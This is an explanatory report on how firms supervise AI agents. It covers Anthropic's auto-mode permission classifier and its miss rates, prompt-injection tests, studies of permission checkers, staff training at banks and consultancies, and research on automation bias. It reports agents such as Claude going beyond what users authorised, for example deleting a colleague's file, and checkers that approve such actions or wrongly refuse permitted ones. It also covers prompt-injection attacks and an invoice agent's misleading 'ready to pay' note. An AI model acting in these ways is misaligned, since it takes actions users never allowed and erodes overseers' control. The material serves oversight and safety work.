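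At launch, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's employees. The first check alone would have blocked 8.5%. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be between 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

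### The evidence for making auto mode the default

Anthropic nonetheless began making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic justified the change by saying auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

The strongest support comes from the experiment with paid testers, in which auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and performed no worse during long sessions. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%, so a tired reviewer adds almost no protection against commands of this kind.

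Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those with risky work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode had more harm overall. If the system flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would be harmful.

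In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attacks on each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results. It reports that business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, and it designed or commissioned all the tests. But it was fairly open about the limits. It published the misses and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its evidence shows that auto mode is safer than a person approving requests inattentively, but does not include a comparison with a rested specialist who has ten requests to read and time to investigate them.

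### When nobody has stated the rule

Independent researchers got much worse results from automatic checks when users had not said exactly what the agent was allowed to do. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of projects without saying that it may delete only the user's own. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's file, and the checker approves.

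During the original tasks, the three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of actions that went beyond the user's authority. Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the same actions, with and without a sentence stating the rules.

| Checker | Unauthorised actions approved, rules unstated | Unauthorised actions approved, rules stated | Authorised actions blocked, rules unstated | Authorised actions blocked, rules stated |
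|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A stronger model did not reliably help, because it still lacked the information it needed. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had found. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. At least in these tasks, stating the rules clearly therefore worked better than improving the check.

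These results are consistent with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, because a command that is dangerous almost anywhere is easier to recognise than the deletion of an ordinary file that belongs to the wrong person. The user may know the unwritten rule against deleting such a file, which gives a human approver an advantage if the request shows whose file it is.

Automatic checkers can also be too strict. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models allow or refuse proposed actions, recorded 471 wrong refusals and 15 wrong approvals. Checkers can be inconsistent as well. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 unauthorised actions to Claude Code's checker in three rounds, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

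The programmer Simon Willison, cited in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, distrusts AI-based protection against prompt injection because the same attack may fail once and succeed the next time. He prefers a sandbox because its limits are fixed. Resilient Cyber argues for using both, since many users would otherwise run agents with no checks at all.

### Which decisions should go to people?

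If a firm can state a limit exactly, a fixed rule enforces it better than a classifier or a person. For example, the wholesaler can use a rule to refuse any payment to an account missing from the supplier file.

A classifier is a better choice than a person for checking frequent actions whose danger is visible in the action itself, such as a command that deletes a whole disk or publishes a password. It can check the five-hundredth command as thoroughly as the first, with little delay for the agent. Even experts are poor at this work, because almost every request is harmless and the dangerous one looks much like the rest.

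People are more useful for rare decisions that depend on facts or aims outside the system. A buyer may know that the firm is about to drop a supplier, and Nair may know that a customer complaining about a £900 order has threatened to sue. The person approving these decisions should also check the request independently. If an agent asks to change a supplier's bank account, the clerk should phone the supplier on the number already on file, because she can't tell from the agent's summary of the email whether the email was forged.

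It makes sense to have both a classifier and a person check a release to a live system or a message to every customer. The classifier can reject the obvious mistakes first, leaving the person fewer requests and more time for each. The person should also see the original records alongside the agent's explanation.

A firm can test its approvals much as it tests its monitors. Once or twice a month, Nair could add a refund request for an order that does not exist and set the payment system to block it even if a clerk approves it. If the clerks approve most of these requests, Nair should first look at how many other requests they had to answer that day and what was on their screens.

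## What do firms teach staff who work with agents?

Most company training in AI still covers general skills, such as writing prompts, with less on how to supervise, interrupt or stop an agent. *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, a Fortune commentary by Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), describes the past two years in roughly these terms. Prompting lessons help a clerk get a useful answer from a chatbot, but they do not prepare her to refuse an agent's payment request. A few large firms, including the American bank BNY and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, have gone further.

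### BNY's bootcamp

All BNY employees must complete a course before they can use Eliza, the bank's internal AI platform, according to OpenAI, one of its suppliers. The Eliza training takes ten hours, according to a CNBC report reposted by BrazilCham.

A smaller group goes on to a 40-hour bootcamp in paid working time. Microsoft, another supplier, reports that 35 people took the first one in April 2025 and that about 2,300 had graduated by the following spring. Each participant must build a working AI prototype that solves a problem from their own part of the bank. They practise on Eliza itself, so the training is much closer to the job than a lecture. But building a prototype is a different skill from supervising an agent that already handles payments.

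OpenAI also reports that 99% of BNY's workforce has had training in generative AI. The number of agents that staff were building rose by 46% after a month of daily seven-minute lessons on prompting and building agents. These figures measure participation in training and interest in building agents. To find out whether staff can catch an agent's mistakes, the bank would have to test them on examples of such mistakes.

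### KPMG's interns and partners

In January 2026 KPMG's American firm taught 600 interns to "think, prompt, check" during a three-day course in Florida. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Inside KPMG's Orlando Lakehouse* that the slogan was "think first, prompt later" until the instructors realised they had to tell people explicitly to check the results. KPMG then introduced the method across the firm and required every employee to take a short lesson on checking. Most of this was general AI training.

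KPMG's programme, launched in the summer for all levels up to partner, has more to do with agents. Employees first take a skills check on how they work with AI. They then follow a personalised mix of coursework, simulated client work and on-the-job practice, according to McCombs School of Business' *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI*.

KPMG and the school based their advice on a study of 523 early-career professionals. The researchers first had AI agents do the work alone, then measured how well people did it with the same AI. About half (50.1%) beat the agent's own result, 25.8% roughly matched it, and 24.1% did worse.

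The people in this last group had basic skills as good as the top group's and criticised the agent's work, but they often pursued irrelevant issues or steered the agent in the wrong direction. Those who only matched the agent tended to accept its output with little scrutiny. So besides being told to check, staff need to know which errors matter in their own field. The study compared people at one point in time, so it does not show whether a course can move someone from one group to another. KPMG also sells advice on workforce training, so it has an interest in whether such courses work.

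### Broad courses and a narrow one

The consulting firm Accenture began teaching the basics of agentic AI to its more than 700,000 staff in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture to Train 700,000 Staffers to Use Agentic AI Technology* (2025). The British bank NatWest is putting all 60,000 of its staff through AI ethics training with the University of Edinburgh (Ingham, 2026, *Natwest to school all 60,000 staff in the ethics of AI*). An ethics course may help an employee question whether the bank should use AI for a decision, but stopping an agent halfway through a job takes different knowledge.

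X0PA, a software company that sells recruitment agents, teaches its customers' recruiters where those agents go wrong, according to IMDA's framework. Recruiters learn that an agent may misread an unusual career, that its evaluations are less reliable for candidates with little recorded history, and that an interview agent may miss how somebody communicates. A recruiter who knows this will read the whole application from a candidate with an unusual career, such as one who spent five years at sea before studying accountancy. X0PA's course probably teaches a supervisor more per hour than the other courses in this section, though it would be of little use with any other agent.

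### Who gets trained

In Human Resources Director's *Employers now have an obligation to build AI skills* (2026), 42% of employees say their employer expects them to learn AI on their own. Most companies that do train staff prepare them for today's AI and not for the jobs they will have later, according to research covered in Dunham's *Why your AI training plan might already be outdated* (2026). Both findings concern AI in general, so probably far fewer employees have learned to supervise agents than have had some AI training.

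Completion rates are also becoming less reliable. HRMorning's *How Agentic AI in Training Is Shifting HR Oversight in 2026* reports that many employees now use AI agents to complete compliance courses. All of a firm's staff could therefore hold certificates in supervising agents without having taken the course themselves. A practical test in front of a trainer is harder to delegate to an agent.

### From handing over a job to reporting a problem

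Supervising an agent starts with choosing which tasks to give it. A useful test is whether the employee would recognise a wrong result. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software from their description but lack the expertise to judge the code. It also advises firms to teach staff when not to use an agent, for instance with confidential data.

The employee then has to state the goal and its limits. "Sort out the café's complaint" leaves the wholesaler's refund agent with many more decisions than "Refund the broken jars on order 7731, up to £86.40, and ask me if we have already sent replacements." IMDA reports that the payments company Ant International is trialling a tool that helps employees do this. They describe a job in plain language and confirm a written procedure before the software converts it into code, so they can spot a missing limit before anything runs.

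To check the result, the employee compares it with the original records and does not rely on the agent's own account.

Staff also need to recognise when an agent is going wrong. It may repeat the same search after an error, contradict itself, or apply a returns policy that the firm has since replaced. Someone then has to interrupt it, which is hard for an employee who has never used the stop button and does not know what happens to half-finished work. Everyone should have stopped an agent at least once in a practice system.

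Finally, employees have to report an agent's mistakes. IMDA recommends giving users a way to report wrong actions and any time they overrule an agent, so that the firm can correct the cause. Reports should include mistakes that an employee caught in time, because the next employee may miss them.

### An exercise: the olive oil from York

BNY has a payment agent that works out whether "York" in an address means the one in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. The wholesaler could build an exercise around the same problem. Sam Okafor, a new clerk in accounts, gets 40 minutes and ten payment requests from the invoice agent, in a copy of the payment system that cannot send money. He does not know how many contain errors. This is the sixth:

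| Field | Agent's request |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Three Gums Olive Oil, 12 Ford Street, York 6302 (new supplier) |
| Country | United Kingdom |
| Goods | 420 bottles ordered, 420 received |
| Purchase order | 6,300.00 |
| Invoice | 6,300.00 |
| Payment | £6,300.00 |
| Agent's note | Order, delivery and invoice match. Ready to pay. |

The quantities and totals do match, but the postcode lacks the letters that British postcodes contain. Okafor opens the original invoice and finds a telephone number that starts with +61, the code for Australia. The purchase order is in Australian dollars. The agent had inferred the country from the town and the currency from the country. If an Australian dollar is worth 50p, the firm owes £3,150 and is about to pay twice that.

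The employee in the exercise might ask the agent whether it is sure. The agent replies that York is a city in the north of England, which is true but doesn't answer the question. He might also correct the currency and approve the payment, but that would fix only one invoice and wouldn't stop the agent from making the same mistake on the next.

A better response is to refuse the payment, record why, and search the agent's other requests for payments to new suppliers abroad. Okafor finds one to a supplier in Perth, which the agent has placed in Scotland, due at four o'clock. The goods came from Australia, so he holds that payment too. Because two errors of the same kind suggest a common cause, he pauses the agent's payments to new suppliers, which his role allows, and telephones the agent's owner. In his report, he lists the two payments, what the documents showed, what he stopped and when.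 He adds that he has not checked payments from earlier days, so the owner knows to check those next.

He should have stopped the agent altogether if he could not tell how far the fault extended. But letting payments to established suppliers in Britain continue is reasonable, because they do not depend on guessing a country. A trainer could accept either decision with a good explanation.

The other eight requests are correct, though one looks odd because the supplier has changed its name. The test includes them because a trainee who refused all ten would catch both errors but leave eight suppliers unpaid. The score should therefore count correct payments approved, as well as errors found, payments held in time and whether Okafor called the right person. The trainer also needs new errors for each group, since colleagues tell each other what was in the test. Even then, Okafor knows he is being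 tested and will probably look harder than he would during normal work.

### What different jobs require

BNY teaches the fundamentals to everyone and more advanced material to engineers, and it runs bootcamps for junior analysts and a series for managers, according to BNY's *AI In the Next Phase*. The series for managers aims to build a culture of experimentation. A firm that wants its agents supervised would have to add something about limits. At the wholesaler, the division might look like this:

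| Role | What they need to be able to do | A way to practise |
|---|---|---|
| Daily user | Set limits for a job, check it against the records, stop the agent | The York exercise |
| Supervisor of several agents | Decide which alert comes first; recognise one fault across many copies | Two alerts at once, one of them false |
| Engineer | Restrict permissions, cancel keys, restore data | Recover a deleted test database from a copy the agent cannot reach |
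| Risk or audit staff | Reconstruct events without relying on the agent's account | Explain the café's double refund from the log |
| Executive | Decide how much authority an agent gets; ask for error rates as well as savings | Decide whether to switch off refunds in the week after Christmas |

Executives also need training, even though they rarely use the agents themselves, because they set the budget for reviewers and decide how fast the firm adds agents. A clerk who has learned to check carefully can't do so if her workload triples.

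### Managers of digital employees

BNY has created roles for supervising its agents. In February 2026 it had 134 "digital employees", its name for larger systems that are each built from several agents. Each has a login, an employee number and a human supervisor who assigns tasks and reviews output. *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026) reports that Rachel Lewis, then head of payment operations, oversaw nine of them in addition to thousands of people. According to Microsoft, the supervisors watch a dashboard of volumes, processing times, missed transactions and approvals, while staff review individual cases.

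BNY is also setting up a Digital Employee Agency, a formal process for deciding whether a job should go to an employee, a contractor or an agent. The process will include scorecards and a procedure for retiring old agents. The bank will need that procedure because the number of its digital employees rose from 70 to more than 130 in under a year, according to Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*.

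One episode shows how hard such a dashboard is to interpret. Reviewers kept sending back some of the payment agent's responses. Microsoft reports that the responses were not wrong and that the reviewers were used to the old way of working. The team responded with coaching and retraining. This could help reviewers accept correct work, but it could also teach them that a good reviewer sends little back. The bank could check by planting a few wrong responses afterwards and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

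An agent can also lead a manager to expect more work from each person. A clerk who spends six minutes preparing a payment completes 70 in a seven-hour day. If an agent prepares the payments and she needs only 30 seconds to review each one, her manager may set a target of 840. She would then have to approve or reject 840 payments a day that she did not prepare, which would cause approval fatigue.

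Some firms instead set targets for the use of AI. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Accenture was warning senior staff to use AI or miss promotion. According to a blog post, *AI Took Away the Entry-Level Work. Is Training About to Get Better?*, KPMG introduced a dashboard that tracked how much its people used AI, and some staff responded by having AI summarise emails they had already read. Those summaries did little harm, but a usage target also gives employees a reason to hand agents work they should do themselves. The share of planted errors caught would be a better target for supervisors.

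### Keeping the skills that agents replace

Okafor could find the error because he knew what an Australian invoice looks like. People usually learn such things from routine work, which firms give to agents first. KPMG estimates that AI now handles tasks that used to take three-quarters of a professional's day.

IMDA worries that new staff will lose this practice and that nobody will know how to do the job by hand when an agent fails. It advises firms to identify the core skills of each job and to give people enough training and real work to keep them. At the wholesaler, refunds-01 sends staff only the refunds above its limit, so a new clerk would start with the hardest cases and never see an ordinary one. Nair could give her five small refunds a day, which would take less than an hour at ten minutes each. This would also keep somebody in practice for when the agent is out of service.

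KPMG is trying to replace some of the lost experience with simulations. *KPMG rebuilds early careers training* (Smith, 2026) describes a fraud exercise, designed like a detective story, in which interns hunted for inconsistencies. Smith doubts that an exercise can fully replace having a partner find an error in a real client's file. In *When AI does entry-level work, how do rookies learn the ropes?* (Crosman, 2026), Carissa Robb, a consultant and former TD Bank executive, argues for combining apprenticeships with the use of AI.

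Interns seem to value learning from people. In KPMG's (2026) survey of 906 of its summer interns, 57% named direct coaching as the most valuable way they had learned, while 3% chose AI-assisted learning, according to Smith. Their most common worry about AI, named by 43%, was that relying on it too much would limit their critical thinking; 5% worried most about losing a job to it. The interns may want to work for KPMG, which could have influenced their answers, and the survey doesn't show what clerks with twenty years in the same job think.

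### What European law requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act obliges firms to train people, but an amendment that Digital Policy Alert records as taking effect on 27 July 2026 weakened this duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the two versions. The original required firms to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks. The new version requires firms to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

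The duty covers firms of every size and extends to contractors who operate AI on a firm's behalf. It also applies to a British wholesaler with no EU office if people in the EU, such as a customer in Dublin, use its agents' output. When choosing measures, firms must consider what staff already know, the context in which they use the AI and the people it affects.

The Act does not mention agents in this article, but a general chatbot course would be hard to defend as training for a clerk who approves an agent's payments. In its guidance *AI literacy*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur expects firms to consider the risks of the specific system and suggests three stages: the basics, more advanced knowledge of the AI in use, and training for particular roles. Firms do not need external certificates, a standard course or an AI officer.

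Firms still face some legal risk under the softer wording. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm, and Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, advises employers to document their training. The regulator's list of what to record includes the training's content, duration and participants. The wholesaler could also record each person's result in the York exercise. The law does not require this, but Nair and her colleagues could use the results to decide whom to train again.

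## Does training make people better at supervising agents?

Training probably helps people supervise agents, but the evidence is limited. No randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared people trained to supervise agents with an untrained group. Most trials test how people respond to single answers from an AI, such as a diagnosis. The few that involve agents are small and mostly compare interfaces rather than training. The most relevant results suggest that practice with feedback works better than a warning, and that knowing the work being supervised matters more than experience with agents.

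### Why people miss an agent's mistakes

In a review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as when a clerk approves a payment in the wrong currency because the agent proposed it. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a supplier billing twice for the same delivery.

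Attention also falls when errors are rare. Suppose an invoice agent gets one payment in 200 wrong and a clerk reviews 70 a day. She will review a wrong payment about once every three days. If she catches half of them, she finds one about once a week. The rest of her checking turns up nothing, which leads her to think it is unnecessary.

If the agent prepares all the payments, she may also lose the skill she needs to recognise a wrong one.

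These problems long predate language models. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in industrial process control. Automation leaves people with monitoring, which they do poorly, and weakens the skills they need to take over. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Linda Skitka and colleagues later found that people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid, according to *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026).

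### Warnings and courses

The cheapest form of training is a warning that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments in which people sorted pictures of fictitious tissue samples by colour. In the first, with 175 students, the 64 who were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its mistakes less often than the 59 who were told nothing about its accuracy. Telling the other 52 that it was right 80% of the time did not have this effect. A general warning also helped in the second experiment, with 198 people.

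The third experiment, with 243 people, was less encouraging. A group who worked without AI misjudged only 4% of the samples on which the AI was wrong. People who saw the AI's suggestions misjudged 35% of these samples, or 32% if they had received a warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. More than 80% of those with AI reported noticing its errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. So they followed the AI about a third of the time when it was wrong, even though they had the skill to do the task and knew that the AI was unreliable.

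A longer course did not make doctors immune to automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included critically evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions.

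Doctors given flawed suggestions for some cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for doctors given only sound ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Both groups had sound suggestions for the other three cases, so the difference on the cases with flawed suggestions was probably about twice as large. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done worse without the course.

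*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people with different training, but it was not a trial of training. Cadets at West Point, the US military academy, switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. They were no more likely than the public to accept correct advice. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the academy's teaching may not explain the gap. Surveys have the same limitation. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* found that people who know more about AI check it more, but did not show that the knowledge causes the checking.

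### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

The most informative experiment on agents is by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, visibly failed a test on two, and had a silent defect on two, meaning that it passed the supplied tests but was wrong. For example, one task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A user could find this defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example.

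The participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had nearly always done some checking beyond the required test, but often the wrong kind, such as asking the agent to check its own work.

Halfway through, Dissanayake and colleagues showed each participant which of their first three solutions had failed. The table shows how much progress participants made on the silent defects before and after this feedback.

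| Step | Before feedback (36 tasks) | After feedback (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

People checked no more often after the feedback, but they chose better checks and understood the results better. This is the best sign so far that practice with feedback can improve the supervision of agents, but the evidence is weak because every participant received the feedback, so there was no comparison group. Some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tasks. One participant also admitted suspecting a trap in the second half, which staff doing routine work would not.

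The effect of seeing a failure may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from only six people, so the true decline could be much smaller.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If these results hold elsewhere, the wholesaler would do better to have the payments agent supervised by someone who knows invoices than by someone who has used many agents.

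### Changing what the supervisor sees

A firm can also try to make errors easier to spot. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen people use to review a web-browsing agent's work. The new screen listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, showed the agent's assumptions and linked every item to the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology company used both versions to judge whether the agent's answers were correct.

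Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old screen and 37 of 48 with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. They spotted wrong answers faster with the new screen, in 230 seconds rather than 271. But when they missed a wrong answer, they were also more confident with the new screen, rating their confidence 4.8 out of 7 rather than 3.6. The green ticks may be part of the reason, because they reflected the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a tick.

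Another approach is to make people stop and think before they accept a plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

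Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions worked best. People who answered them accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed reliably from people who got no questions. When the analysis adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without questions. Because the results depend so much on the method of analysis, a firm has little reason to add such questions to its approval screens.

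The clearest gain came from giving people new information. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, three of which were wrong. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in earlier tests, and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The light is a second opinion, similar to a monitor, so its benefit depends on the other models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

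Explanations from the AI are of limited help. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. For a payment, an agent could meet that condition by linking to the original invoice, but not by explaining at length why the payment is sound.

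People also rely less on wrong advice if they decide before seeing it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* calls the evidence for this preliminary and suggests using the method for high-risk decisions. With an agent, deciding first can mean doing the whole job, which makes the agent pointless. But a clerk could do only the part that matters. Before opening a request to pay a new supplier, she could write down the country, currency and total from the original invoice, which takes about a minute.

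### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is an observational study that covers far more people than any of these experiments. It analyses about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used the coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task from novice to expert. It considered how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation must follow would count as an expert in that task.

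The model also classified each session by whether it succeeded. The strictest measure, verified success, required firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, while groups from intermediate upwards did so in 28–33%. In sessions where something went wrong, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for the other groups.

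Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Most of the benefit of expertise came between novice and intermediate level. This is encouraging for firms, because teaching a clerk the basics of a subject is much easier than making her an expert.

However, the study does not show that teaching her would raise her success rate. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, subject and month, but novices and experts can differ in other ways, such as how clearly they write or how much time they have. Both the expertise score and the verdict on success came from the same transcript, so a person whose session goes smoothly may look more expert. Experts may also run more tests, which would give them more verified successes even if their work were no better.

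A successful session also does not show that the person supervised the agent well. The code can pass its tests and still contain a silent defect like the missing refunds, and Anthropic could not observe whether anyone later used the code.

### Losing the skill to judge the work

A firm might train its supervisors well and then lose the benefit as they stop doing the work themselves. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% during the three months after.

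A fall of six percentage points is large, but it may not all be lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups of doctors, so the patients may have differed. The centres also carried out many more examinations in the second period, which may have left the doctors more tired or rushed. Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and looked less carefully without it.

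A trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, published by Anthropic in January 2026, examined whether using AI keeps people from acquiring skills in the first place. They had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. The group with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the group without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which supervisors have to do. The group with AI finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant.

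Shen and Tamkin assigned people to groups at random, so their trial is stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study. But the trial was small, the quiz came straight after a single short task, and the AI was a chat assistant, not an agent. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write the code, though they had chosen their own approach. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* cites a similar result from a study at the Wharton business school. Compared with students who had never used generative AI, those who practised with it did better during practice but 17% worse in an exam without it.

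People may also learn to repeat an AI's mistakes. After Vicente and Matute switched off the AI in their third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still misjudged 24% of the samples on which it had been wrong, compared with 15% for people who had received a warning and 6% for people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people's later judgement, but the difference between 15% and 24% was not statistically significant.

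### Is human oversight a false comfort?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 such policies and found that they rely on people for tasks they mostly cannot do, according to the research, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The policies make it easier to adopt a flawed system, because a person is supposedly checking it, and they shift the blame to that person when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the related argument that reviewing agents' outputs alone does not reliably catch their errors.

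A reviewer could leave a firm worse off if the firm feels reassured enough to give the agent more work. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful mistakes a year and a reviewer catches 39% of them, the rate in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Then 61 get through. If the firm doubles the agent's workload and the mistakes double too, 122 get through, more than the 100 with the original workload and no reviewer.

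People usually reply that these failures come from bad working conditions, which a firm can fix. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives this view some support. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and strongest among online workers with no stake in the result. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. A better interface could reduce that effort.

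Even experts can be misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Lighter workloads have limits too. In Anthropic's test of approval requests, described earlier, even people at the start of a session missed about five in six dangerous commands.

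These measures probably help, but none has yet made people reliable enough to be the only safeguard against a serious mistake. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works before relying on it. He does not conclude that organisations should remove people from the process. A firm can apply Green's rule to agents. If its reviewers catch half of the planted errors, it should plan for half of the real ones to get through and limit what the agent can do accordingly.

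### Measuring a supervisor's skill

Confidence is a poor measure of skill, as the 79% in the coding experiment shows. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote standing rules for an agent felt as much in control as people who approved every action, but blocked fewer of the actions that went too far.

Planted errors, like the fake refund requests described earlier, directly measure how many errors reviewers catch. The firm also has to count how often reviewers correctly leave the agent's work alone, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends. Suppose the wholesaler plants 20 errors among 400 payment requests and compares two clerks with someone who approves everything.

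| Reviewer | Planted errors caught (of 20) | Correct payments approved (of 380) | All decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 380 | 95% |
| Clerk A | 12 | 376 | 97% |
| Clerk B | 16 | 304 | 80% |

The last column makes the careless reviewer look better than Clerk B, so the firm should keep the first two figures separate. Clerk B caught four more errors but held up 76 correct payments. Sorting those out at ten minutes each would take almost 13 hours, which is worthwhile for payments of £50,000 but not for refunds of £20. Twenty errors are too few to rank the clerks, because Clerk A's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The firm should also include some requests that are somebody else's to decide, to see whether the clerk passes them on.

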